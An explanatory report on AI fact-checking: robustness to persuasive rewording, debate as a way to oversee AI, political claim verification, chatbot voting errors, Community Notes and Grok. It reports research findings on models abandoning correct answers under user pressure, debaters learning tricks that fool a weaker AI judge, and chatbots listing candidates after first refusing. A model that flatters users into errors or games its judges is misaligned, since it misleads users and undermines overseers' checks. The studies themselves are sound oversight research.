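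The most accurate model's accuracy on FEVER fell from 94.3 to 76.4 percent, a loss of 17.9 points. A neutral paraphrase of the same claims lowered its accuracy by only about 3 points, so new wording alone does not explain the fall. Two larger models lost about 14 and 15 points.

Most of the errors were true claims that the model judged false after they were reworded. Among claims it had originally judged correctly, the model with evidence rejected 39 percent of the true ones after rewording and accepted 7 percent of the false ones. Without evidence, it accepted 31 percent of the false ones. Evidence therefore gave good protection against persuasive falsehoods, but the model made more mistakes about persuasive truths. Such a system might harm an honest campaigner who writes with passion more than it would harm a liar.

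Some of the loss may come from the reworded claims themselves. The researchers had people check a sample and dropped the rewording methods that changed the verdict too often. Fewer than 1.5 percent of the remaining claims had switched between true and false, but a method only had to preserve the labels of just over 80 percent of its claims to be kept. Some of the other claims had presumably become too unclear to judge.

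The models were also small and openly available, with at most about eight billion parameters, and leading models might do better. The claims were English sentences checked against Wikipedia, and political speeches or social media posts might cause different errors.

### Talking a model out of a correct answer

A common test of how models handle disagreement in conversation is to ask a question with a known answer, disagree with the model's reply and ask again. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) ran this test with trivia questions on two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. When their first answer was right, the models switched to a wrong one in 41.8 and 43.1 percent of cases. The same objections led them to correct only about 13 percent of their wrong answers.

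Larger models also abandoned correct answers when the persuasion continued. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models on difficult multiple-choice questions, with three rounds of misleading persuasion. GPT-4o did best but kept only 27 percent of its correct answers. It is now an old model, and the newest ones may do better.

In every comparison in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models were less likely to accept a counterargument when their original answer was correct. But a counterargument with more reasoning persuaded them more often, whether or not the reasoning was right, and a casual, confident contradiction succeeded 84.5 percent of the time. The study recommends asking the model to evaluate the competing answers in a new conversation, so that neither comes from the user it is talking to.

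A model that never changed its mind would be useless in another way, since users are sometimes right. Whether disagreement helps overall depends on three quantities: the share *a* of first answers that are right, the share *c* of right answers that the model abandons, and the share *r* of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is

change = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *c*

The two small models abandoned about 42 percent of their right answers (*c*) and corrected about 13 percent of their wrong ones (*r*). At those rates, disagreement would raise accuracy only if fewer than 24 percent of the first answers were right. A model that starts with 80 percent of its answers right and corrects 43 percent of its errors would gain if it abandoned fewer than about 11 percent of its right answers.

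Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that the effect of challenging a model's answer can depend on how much the model may write before it answers again. Lee challenged four small open models. When one of them, Qwen3-4B, could use at most 96 tokens (roughly 70 words) for its reply, the challenge left its accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 percent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Some of the apparent weakness in earlier tests may therefore come from forcing models to answer briefly. Because Lee's challenges gave no reasons, the study didn't test whether a longer reply would protect a model against a skilful liar.

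### Ratings that reward convincing errors

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, so it matters whether people rate convincing errors highly. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who heard a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 among people who heard the case against. The first group also found the chatbot more informative and less hostile, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. People showed a similar preference in the second experiment.

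The preference may have had little to do with falsehood, because participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, and people tend to like a partner who agrees with them. The combined results are also unclear. One passage in the paper reports that ratings across all four experiments favoured the chatbots arguing against the theories, but this contradicts the paper's abstract and discussion.

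Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to the training process. They trained a second model to predict how far each reply would change a listener's opinion, then had the chatbot generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the highest-scoring one. Ordinary chatbot training also uses a second model, but that model predicts approval. In the openly available models, this selection made the chatbot more persuasive and slightly less accurate, although nobody had asked for falsehoods. The selection did not change the chatbot itself, so full training on such scores could have a larger effect.

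AI researchers became interested in debate mainly because raters cannot check every fact, especially when a model knows more about the subject than they do.

### Two opponents before a judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In principle, the method would work on any claim, including a human lie that one debater is assigned to defend.

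In a debate, one side might cite the 12 percent fall in US greenhouse gas emissions between 2007 and 2017 as proof of a long decline. The opponent could accept the figures but point out that emissions were slightly lower in 1990 than in 2017. The first debater would then have to defend the choice of 2007, and the judge would need to check only one more number. In a more complicated disagreement, the opponent would attack one step of the argument, then one part of that step, until the question was simple enough for the judge to decide. An opponent, unlike a system that searches for contradictory documents, has a reason to look for what the speaker left out.

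Some evidence suggests that corrections work. After a chatbot had promoted conspiracy theories to participants, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told them that it had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But unlike the judge of a debate, these participants knew which chatbot to believe.

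### Testing debate on COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate with 121 factual claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each judge first decided whether a claim was true, then read three rounds of argument and decided again. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and could cite references. In the comparison format, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, and that answer was right about half the time. Judges could ask questions in both formats.

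| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups, but its advantage over the single adviser was clear only among judges with mainstream views. Sceptics improved with either format. They finished 4.7 points higher after a debate than after hearing the single adviser, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five if the formats were equally good.

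When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer against judges whose first answer was correct, only 49.3 percent of the judges kept their answer. When the adviser was right and the judges had started out wrong, 74.7 percent switched to the correct answer, so truth did have some advantage. Accuracy still fell in the sessions where the adviser and judge disagreed, because more judges had started out right than wrong.

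Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have received by always claiming 50 percent confidence.

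Debate can easily outperform an adviser who is wrong half the time, however, and most chatbots are right more often than that. In this experiment, judges reached the right answer in about 84 percent of the sessions with a correct adviser and 37 percent of those with a wrong one. If those rates held, an adviser who was right more than about 70 percent of the time would have produced better verdicts than debate did. Debate is most useful when a listener has no idea how far to trust the adviser, which is also when a liar does best.

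A larger study supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), 507 people took part in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

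These judges started below 50 percent, so a debate that only confused them would also have raised their accuracy towards chance. With an average of about a hundred people in each experiment, 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing. A weighted vote among several judges gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

### When the judge is another model

Human judges are slow and expensive, so a system that checked millions of claims would need AI judges. In Rahman and colleagues' study, an AI judge was right 69.8 percent of the time after a debate, about as often as human judges. AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time.

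The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues had mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent. The fall was large enough to be a concern but could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison was fairer than in the COVID-19 study because the single adviser defended its own answer, not one the researchers had assigned. The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from adding the critic.

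| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

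In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might point to an input that would make a program fail, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. After the critic spoke, the judge checked far less often and reported the critic's disagreement as testimony. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis that fits their results.

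A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Judges therefore seem to have benefited from a better checker's second opinion rather than from watching someone struggle to defend an error. The critics also argued for their own conclusions, so the experiment tested whether debate catches honest mistakes and provides less evidence about whether it catches lies.

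Earlier experiments also suggest that debate helps partly by bringing out evidence. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped most when the debaters could read a passage the judge could not see, and the benefit shrank when the judge could read it too. Debate would therefore suit a fact-checker, which has more documents than it can read.

### Can a skilled debater win with a lie?

Proponents of debate hope that honesty gives a debater an advantage. Most experiments test this by assigning one model the wrong answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out that a model arguing for a wrong answer is not necessarily lying. If it believes that answer, it may defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one, and the debate is then between two sincere speakers, one of them mistaken.

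They therefore asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and kept 145 questions on which the models answered consistently. The models then argued both for and against their stated views before an AI judge. They won more often when arguing for those views, as proponents of debate would hope. But when another model compared the arguments side by side, it rated those against the speaker's own view as higher in quality, especially in clarity and relevance. When the speakers took turns, the second had a significant advantage. Because the questions had no correct answers, these results don't measure how often debate leads a judge to the truth.

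Groups of judges can also talk one another into errors. In the 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a claim before deciding. When the judges on a panel were all alike, a minority with the right answer switched more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels with different kinds of judges. This gives some support to Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who argue that a dishonest debater could exploit a judge's systematic errors and that a varied jury would be harder to exploit.

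The danger grows if developers use debate for training, because a model rewarded for every win will learn whatever tactics win. Carro and colleagues describe two recent tests. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models through debate before a weaker AI judge. The models became more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but they also learned tricks that fooled the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that models trained through debate learned to exploit the judge less than models given standard training on an AI judge's ratings. Training through debate may therefore be safer than the standard method but still leave the judge vulnerable to debaters that learn its weaknesses.

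### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest debater can also lose when the opponent does nothing to trick the judge, if the opponent's argument contains a flaw that is too hard to locate. One side can produce, with little effort, a false argument that the other side cannot refute with any reasonable amount of work. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Barnes described it in 2020, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats it as a major obstacle for the theory of debate.

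Suppose an argument for a false conclusion has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater is sure the conclusion is false but cannot tell which step is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one. If the honest debater picks a step at random, it will be sound 999 times out of 1,000, and the dishonest debater will then appear to be right.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate to deal with this. The first debater divides its argument into smaller claims, and the second gives each of them a probability. The second debater can therefore express a general doubt and no longer has to name the broken step. The first debater may then challenge any probability it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

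This works only for problems that can be divided so that, roughly, small errors in the probabilities of the parts don't change the final answer. The 1,000-step argument fails that condition. If the steps are independent and each has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has a 37 percent chance of being right (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At 99.99 percent per step, it has a 90 percent chance, and no judge could tell 99.9 percent from 99.99 percent by examining a single step.

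## How can a machine judge political claims that people dispute?

A debate can lead a judge to the right answer only if a right answer exists. Political claims often combine several questions, some of which have no right answer. Mike Pence, a former US vice president, said that US abortion law was "more aligned with China and North Korea" than with Western European law. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* records that the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated this claim Mostly False. The table separates the questions a checker would have to decide.

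| Part of the claim | In this example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | How many weeks into a pregnancy each country allows abortion on request | The text of the laws |
| Choice of comparison | Whether "aligned" refers only to week limits or also to later exceptions and public funding | Nothing, though a checker can give the result for each |
| Value judgement | That the United States should not have laws like North Korea's | Nothing |
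| Forecast | None, but Pence might have added that a stricter law would reduce abortions | Later events |

Until 2022, Supreme Court rulings prevented US states from banning abortion before about 24 weeks, while many European countries allowed it on request only in the first 12 to 14 weeks. A speaker who gave only those figures would be accurate but misleading, because many of those countries allow later abortions on broad grounds. The meaning of the comparison also depends on when the speaker made it, because the Court has since overturned those rulings.

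A machine could look up the laws, report where the United States resembles Europe and where it doesn't, and leave the value judgement to the reader. PolitiFact, however, has to give the whole claim a single label. That is easier for a claim like congresswoman Sara Jacobs's statement that the government shutdowns of 2013 and 2018 each cost the economy billions of dollars. PolitiFact rated it True, and a checker can confirm this with little more than economists' estimates.

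### Where the labels come from

PolitiFact rates statements as True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire. A True statement must be accurate and leave out nothing significant, while a Half True one is partly accurate but omits important details. The scale therefore combines accuracy with completeness, and an editor has to decide how much an omission matters. The journalism institute Poynter (2017) calls assigning a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method".

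Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, compared PolitiFact's ratings with those of the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Her abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reports that both outlets had checked only about one statement in ten. On those statements their ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures agreement beyond what luck would produce:

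κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two checkers agreed on 70 percent of claims and would agree on 40 percent by chance, kappa would be (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.5. Lim found that the two outlets agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on claims in the Half True to Mostly False range.

Studies that ignore small differences in rating find much more agreement. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The two sites rated 228 of them differently, but after the researchers adjusted for minor differences, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions* (Tucker, 2016) counted 81 claims that seven news organisations checked during and just after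 a debate. More than one organisation had checked 24 of these, and they nearly always reached the same conclusion. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* reports at least 95 percent agreement between leading fact-checkers on campaign advertisements in 2012.

Fact-checkers mostly agree on whether a claim is closer to true or false, but disagree more about how far it is from the truth. They could still share a bias, which comparing their verdicts would not reveal. A machine can reasonably aim to match the broad verdict, but matching the exact label partly means predicting an editor's preferences.

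### The charge of partisan selection

Critics of fact-checkers often object to which claims they choose to check. Suppose the politicians in each of two parties make a total of 1,000 checkable statements, 100 of them false. A fact-checker examines 60 false and 40 true statements from the first party, and 30 false and 70 true ones from the second. Every verdict is correct, but the published record makes the first party look twice as dishonest as the second.

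Fact-checkers do not claim to take random samples. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) lists what earlier research found to guide their choices, including whether they can check the claim, what evidence exists and how widely the claim has spread. Different outlets can choose many of the same statements. *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Washington Post had checked 77.4 percent of the statements by President Trump that PolitiFact checked. That is far more than the one in ten in Lim's comparison, perhaps because both outlets followed the president so closely.

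Checks that journalists did not choose provide a stronger reply. On the social network X, users can ask Grok, the network's chatbot, or Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether a post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied 1.67 million such requests in English from February to September 2025. Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both tools were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research with professional fact-checkers and with panels of ordinary people had found the same pattern.

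This makes it less likely that journalists' choices alone explain the difference between the parties. It doesn't rule out bias, because users also choose what to question, and the chatbots have learned partly from fact-checkers' articles. A direct test would be to have people check a random sample of each party's statements without knowing who made them.

Fact-checkers' choice of which claims to check also misleads machines about how common true claims are. Wack and Warren calculate that 39 fact-checking organisations rated only 8 percent of claims true. But when X users asked Grok about posts in early 2026, it rated 51.4 percent true, excluding posts on which it gave no definite verdict. Grok makes mistakes, but on a sample of these posts Perplexity agreed with about four in five of its "true" verdicts and a similar share of its "false" ones.

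A system that learned its prior from fact-checkers' archives would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that a post people ask about is true. Suppose it finds evidence that is four times as likely if a post is true as if it is false. With the archives' prior of 8 percent, it would give the post a 26 percent chance of being true, compared with 81 percent if it started from a prior of 51.4 percent.

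### Language models on politicians' statements

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact's archive. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, and had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels or indicate that there was too little information. Without web search, standard models scored roughly 10 to 30 percent on macro-F1. Models that reasoned at length before answering scored only about 6 points higher on average.

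Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 50 points. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page. The best results, around 90 percent, came from giving the models summaries of PolitiFact articles. But each summary stated PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim in question was usually at the top of the list, so the experiment mainly shows that models can find and apply a published verdict.

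All these models date from early 2025 or before. Newer models reached about 90 percent on VeriTaS with web search, but that test has only three bands. On the six-point scale, a model can be marked wrong for choosing Half True where PolitiFact chose Mostly False, even though another fact-checker might also choose Half True. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites an early study in which ChatGPT correctly judged 72 percent of 12,000 PolitiFact claims, well above the scores on the six-point scale.

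The PolitiFact experiment also measured the political leaning of the websites that GPT models cited, based on whether Democrats or Republicans had shared each site more on Twitter. The cited sites tended to have high reliability ratings and a left-leaning audience, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact itself. The researchers could not tell whether the model, the search engine or a real link between reliability and leaning caused this. A site's audience is also an imperfect guide to its content. Because the accuracy scores combine all politicians, they do not show whether the models made more mistakes about one party.

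Other studies found political differences in what models write, which is not the same as factual error. *IssueBench* (2025) compared models' writing on 20 political issues with the views of US voters, and found it closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' on all but three. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) asked a small Llama model to write passages supporting claims about Donald Trump, and it refused. The refusals changed which documents a fact-checking system retrieved, but its final verdicts stayed much the same. Search results may therefore correct some of a model's leaning, though a test of one small model is weak evidence for this.

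The language of a claim also affects how well models judge it. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) gave eight open models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages and measured the chance that a model would score a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. This chance was 4.6 percentage points higher in English than in the other languages on average, and 12 to 13 points higher for the two smallest models. The claims were identical, so the gap cannot come from differences between countries' politics. The same model may therefore be slightly less likely to catch a politician's lie in Portuguese than in English.

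### Chatbots and the rules for voting

Voter registration deadlines are facts that election offices publish. Chatbots still gave many wrong answers about such rules before the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to a test of seven chatbots that McQue (2026) reported on for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, and its founder describes it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The testers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked about candidates and voting rules in 63 close races. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics contained wrong or outdated information, and 5.9 percent could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip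 a required step. Across all questions, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error.

On voting questions, one in three of the answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, mentions that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The chatbots failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish and 14 percent of the same questions in English.

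Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface with answers from the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. The errors suggest that the main problem was finding current official pages, which better search could fix, and had little to do with politics.

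NPR also ran a smaller test of whether chatbots would recommend candidates in New York. Five chatbots refused at first. When the testers said they were in a hurry, all but Gemini listed candidates for a liberal and a conservative voter, though none did so for an independent. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to produce a particular response and did not reflect normal use. Anthropic said that Claude's lists responded to the criteria in the prompts, and that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts the share of conversations about elections or voting at 0.51 percent. Both figures measure how often people ask, so they don't address the complaint about wrong deadlines.

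The commissioned test also included hostile questions based on political attacks. In the answers, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent of citations, while local news rose to 31 percent and partisan outlets also gained. An attacker who chooses the question can therefore change which sources a chatbot consults. All the attacks were on Democrats, so the test can't show whether chatbots treat the parties alike. MIT researchers studying how chatbots' election answers vary between users told the New York Times that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

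### Community Notes

X handles disputed posts through Community Notes, which relies on volunteers and an algorithm instead of editors. Volunteers write short notes, with sources, on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm then looks for notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree.

A simple average would let the larger political group win. The algorithm instead tries to explain each rating with a formula:

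predicted rating = *m* + *i*(*u*) + *i*(*n*) + *f*(*u*) × *f*(*n*)

- *m* is the overall average.
- *i*(*u*) is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who rates most notes helpful.
- *i*(*n*) is the note's general helpfulness.
- *f*(*u*) and *f*(*n*) are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash.

Only the ratings are known at the start. The algorithm adjusts all the other numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the ratings. It has no data on who is on the left or the right, but people with similar politics tend to rate notes alike. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that negative values of *f*(*u*) usually correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones.

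X normally shows a note publicly when *i*(*n*) reaches about 0.40. In the made-up example below, *m* is 0.1, both raters have a leniency of 0, and their viewpoints are +1 and −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness, *i*(*n*) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Viewpoint, *f*(*n*) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Predicted rating by the rater at +1 | 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.1 + 0 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.7 |
| Predicted rating by the rater at −1 | 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.4 | 0.1 + 0 + 0.6 − 0 = 0.7 |
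| Result | Not shown | Shown |

Ratings can't go below zero, so −0.4 means a very low rating. If nine out of ten raters were at +1, Note A's average predicted rating would be 0.68, almost the same as Note B's 0.7, and a majority vote would hardly distinguish them. But the algorithm attributes Note A's popularity to shared viewpoint, so Note A's *i*(*n*) stays at 0.1 and the note fails.

The algorithm also applies a penalty that pulls *i*(*n*) towards zero, so that a handful of enthusiastic ratings can't get a note published. Suppose the other terms leave 0.6 of every rating for the note's helpfulness to explain, and the penalty has a made-up weight of 2. With *k* ratings, the best estimate is then

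*i*(*n*) = 0.6 × *k* / (*k* + 2)

Two ratings give 0.30, which is too low, while 20 ratings give 0.55. A good note on an obscure post may therefore never appear.

The system's main weakness is that it covers few posts. Wack and Warren looked up 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Volunteers had written notes on 15.6 percent of them, but only 3.3 percent of all the posts displayed one. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which typically answered within a minute.

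The system also cannot confirm that a doubted post is true, because X's rules allow only notes that call a post misleading to appear. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, and raters marked these helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6 percent of ratings against 50.0).

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which are labeled and go through the same rating process. Li and Bakker built such a system and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence, and published 1,614 notes. They used more than 108,000 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 notes people had written on the same posts.

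Raters in the political centre scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human-written ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Left-leaning raters favoured the AI's notes by nearly as much, but right-leaning raters favoured them by only about 0.01. The advantage was clear on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, but small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

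Thirteen percent of the AI's notes qualified for display, compared with 18 percent of human notes. AI writers may respond only after enough users have flagged a post, so their notes usually arrive later and collect fewer ratings, and the penalty lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18). Both comparisons measure what raters liked, not whether the notes were correct. Raters tended to describe the AI's notes as more neutral in language and better sourced, but a skilful false note could also have these qualities.

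AI systems wrote about 18 percent of the notes that X rated helpful in early January 2026, up from 11 percent in December, according to the news site Indicator. The site also reports Zhou and Hou's estimate that fewer people wrote, requested and rated notes in the three months after Grok joined X than earlier trends predicted. AI can replace the missing writers, but the algorithm still needs human raters from both sides.

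### Asking Grok instead

Grok answers almost anyone who asks, including about true posts, but its verdicts do not need approval from people who disagree. Renault and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate a sample of the posts Grok had judged. In the updated figures that Wack and Warren cite, Grok agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9 percent of 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3 percent. Grok therefore agreed with the professionals about as often as they agreed with each other, a result that reflects the difficulty of the posts as much as Grok's skill.

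Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6 percent of the posts both had judged, and in 13.6 percent of cases one rated a post true and the other false. Grok's users were much more likely to be Republicans, and Perplexity's to be Democrats. If that continues, supporters of the two parties may consult different machines and sometimes get opposite answers.

Many of Grok's answers are also hard to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4 percent named a source or gave a link, while 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches. Grok is also weak on fast-moving events, as is any system that depends on search. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found inaccurate and contradictory answers about the conflict of June 2025. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a mixed record in the larger war of 2026, when Grok sometimes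 relied on professional fact-checkers.

### Why agreement between opponents is evidence of truth

When people approve a note that hurts their own side, their approval is stronger evidence that the note is correct, much like testimony against interest. Suppose a note corrects a right-wing politician. Left-leaning raters would approve it 90 percent of the time if it is correct and 70 percent of the time if it is wrong, because they enjoy it either way, so their approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Right-leaning raters would approve it 50 percent of the time if it is correct and 10 percent of the time if it is wrong, a ratio of 5.

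If the two groups judge independently, approval from both has a ratio of 1.3 × 5, or about 6.4, and raises the probability that the note is correct from 50 to 87 percent. Most of that increase comes from the raters who would have preferred to reject the note. The Community Notes formula roughly captures this, since a note can get a high *i*(*n*) only if its opponents rate it better than its viewpoint predicts.

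In Wack and Warren's data, X displayed notes on 7.0 percent of the posts that Grok judged false and on 1.6 percent of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts are correct, a displayed note is about 4.4 times as likely on a false post as on a true one, and it raises the chance that a post is false from 49 to about 81 percent. The absence of a note lowers that chance only to 47 percent. Grok's errors make these figures less reliable, and more than a third of the notes on "true" posts added context or corrected details without disputing the main claim.

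Agreement between opposing sides is a poor guide to truth in two situations. First, both sides may share a mistake, such as the belief that swallowing watermelon seeds causes indigestion. They would then approve a wrong note about as readily as a correct one, and the likelihood ratio would fall towards 1. Second, one side may reject a true claim because it conflicts with a belief important to the group. A correct note on such a subject would look like Note A, with a strong viewpoint and little general helpfulness, and X would never show it. The most divisive falsehoods are therefore the hardest to correct by consensus, and a politician can exploit this by telling lies that supporters are determined to defend.

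The same incentive applies to AI writers. Training a model to maximise *i*(*n*) would reward it for neutral wording and good sources, but also for leaving out any true fact that one side refuses to accept.

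## What does a language model learn about truth from text that contains lies?

Pretraining trains a language model to predict text, whether the text is true or false. Yet models trained this way learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. They often answer correctly when their training text contained conflicting answers, and researchers can detect some of the distinction in a model's internal activity. Nobody labelled the text as true or false, so something in it must correlate with truth and also help to predict the next word.

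### When larger models repeated more misconceptions

In 2021, better prediction seemed to make models less truthful. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model tested, the largest version of GPT-3, answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. For example, only the largest GPT-3 answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The smallest answered "You smash a mirror", and a mid-sized one answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces.

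Lin and colleagues call a false answer that is probable given the training text an *imitative falsehood*. A model that predicts human writing better should produce more of them. But two features of the test may have exaggerated the trend. The researchers chose 437 of the questions by trying candidates on the largest GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently got right. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, so a small model could score well by saying very little. Only 21 percent of the best model's answers were both truthful and informative.

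The trend has since reversed. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) replaced the test's multiple-choice format because a model could sometimes raise its score by picking the odd one out. They also note that the highest scorers are now often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, scored about 85 percent using retrieved documents.

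High scores on TruthfulQA, an old public test, call for some caution. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the test's questions have leaked into training data. The high scorers are also chatbots that developers trained further on human ratings and other signals, so their scores don't show what a model learns from predicting text alone. To find that out, researchers have to look at how true and false statements are distributed in the text.

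### Writers who resemble one another

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that a model can answer more truthfully by modelling the writers of its training text than by giving the most common answer in that text. Sources that are accurate on one subject tend to be accurate on others, and they may share features such as a formal style. The researchers call such a group of sources a *persona*. A model that recognises the persona behind a passage can better predict the rest of it, including statements on subjects it has never seen that writer discuss.

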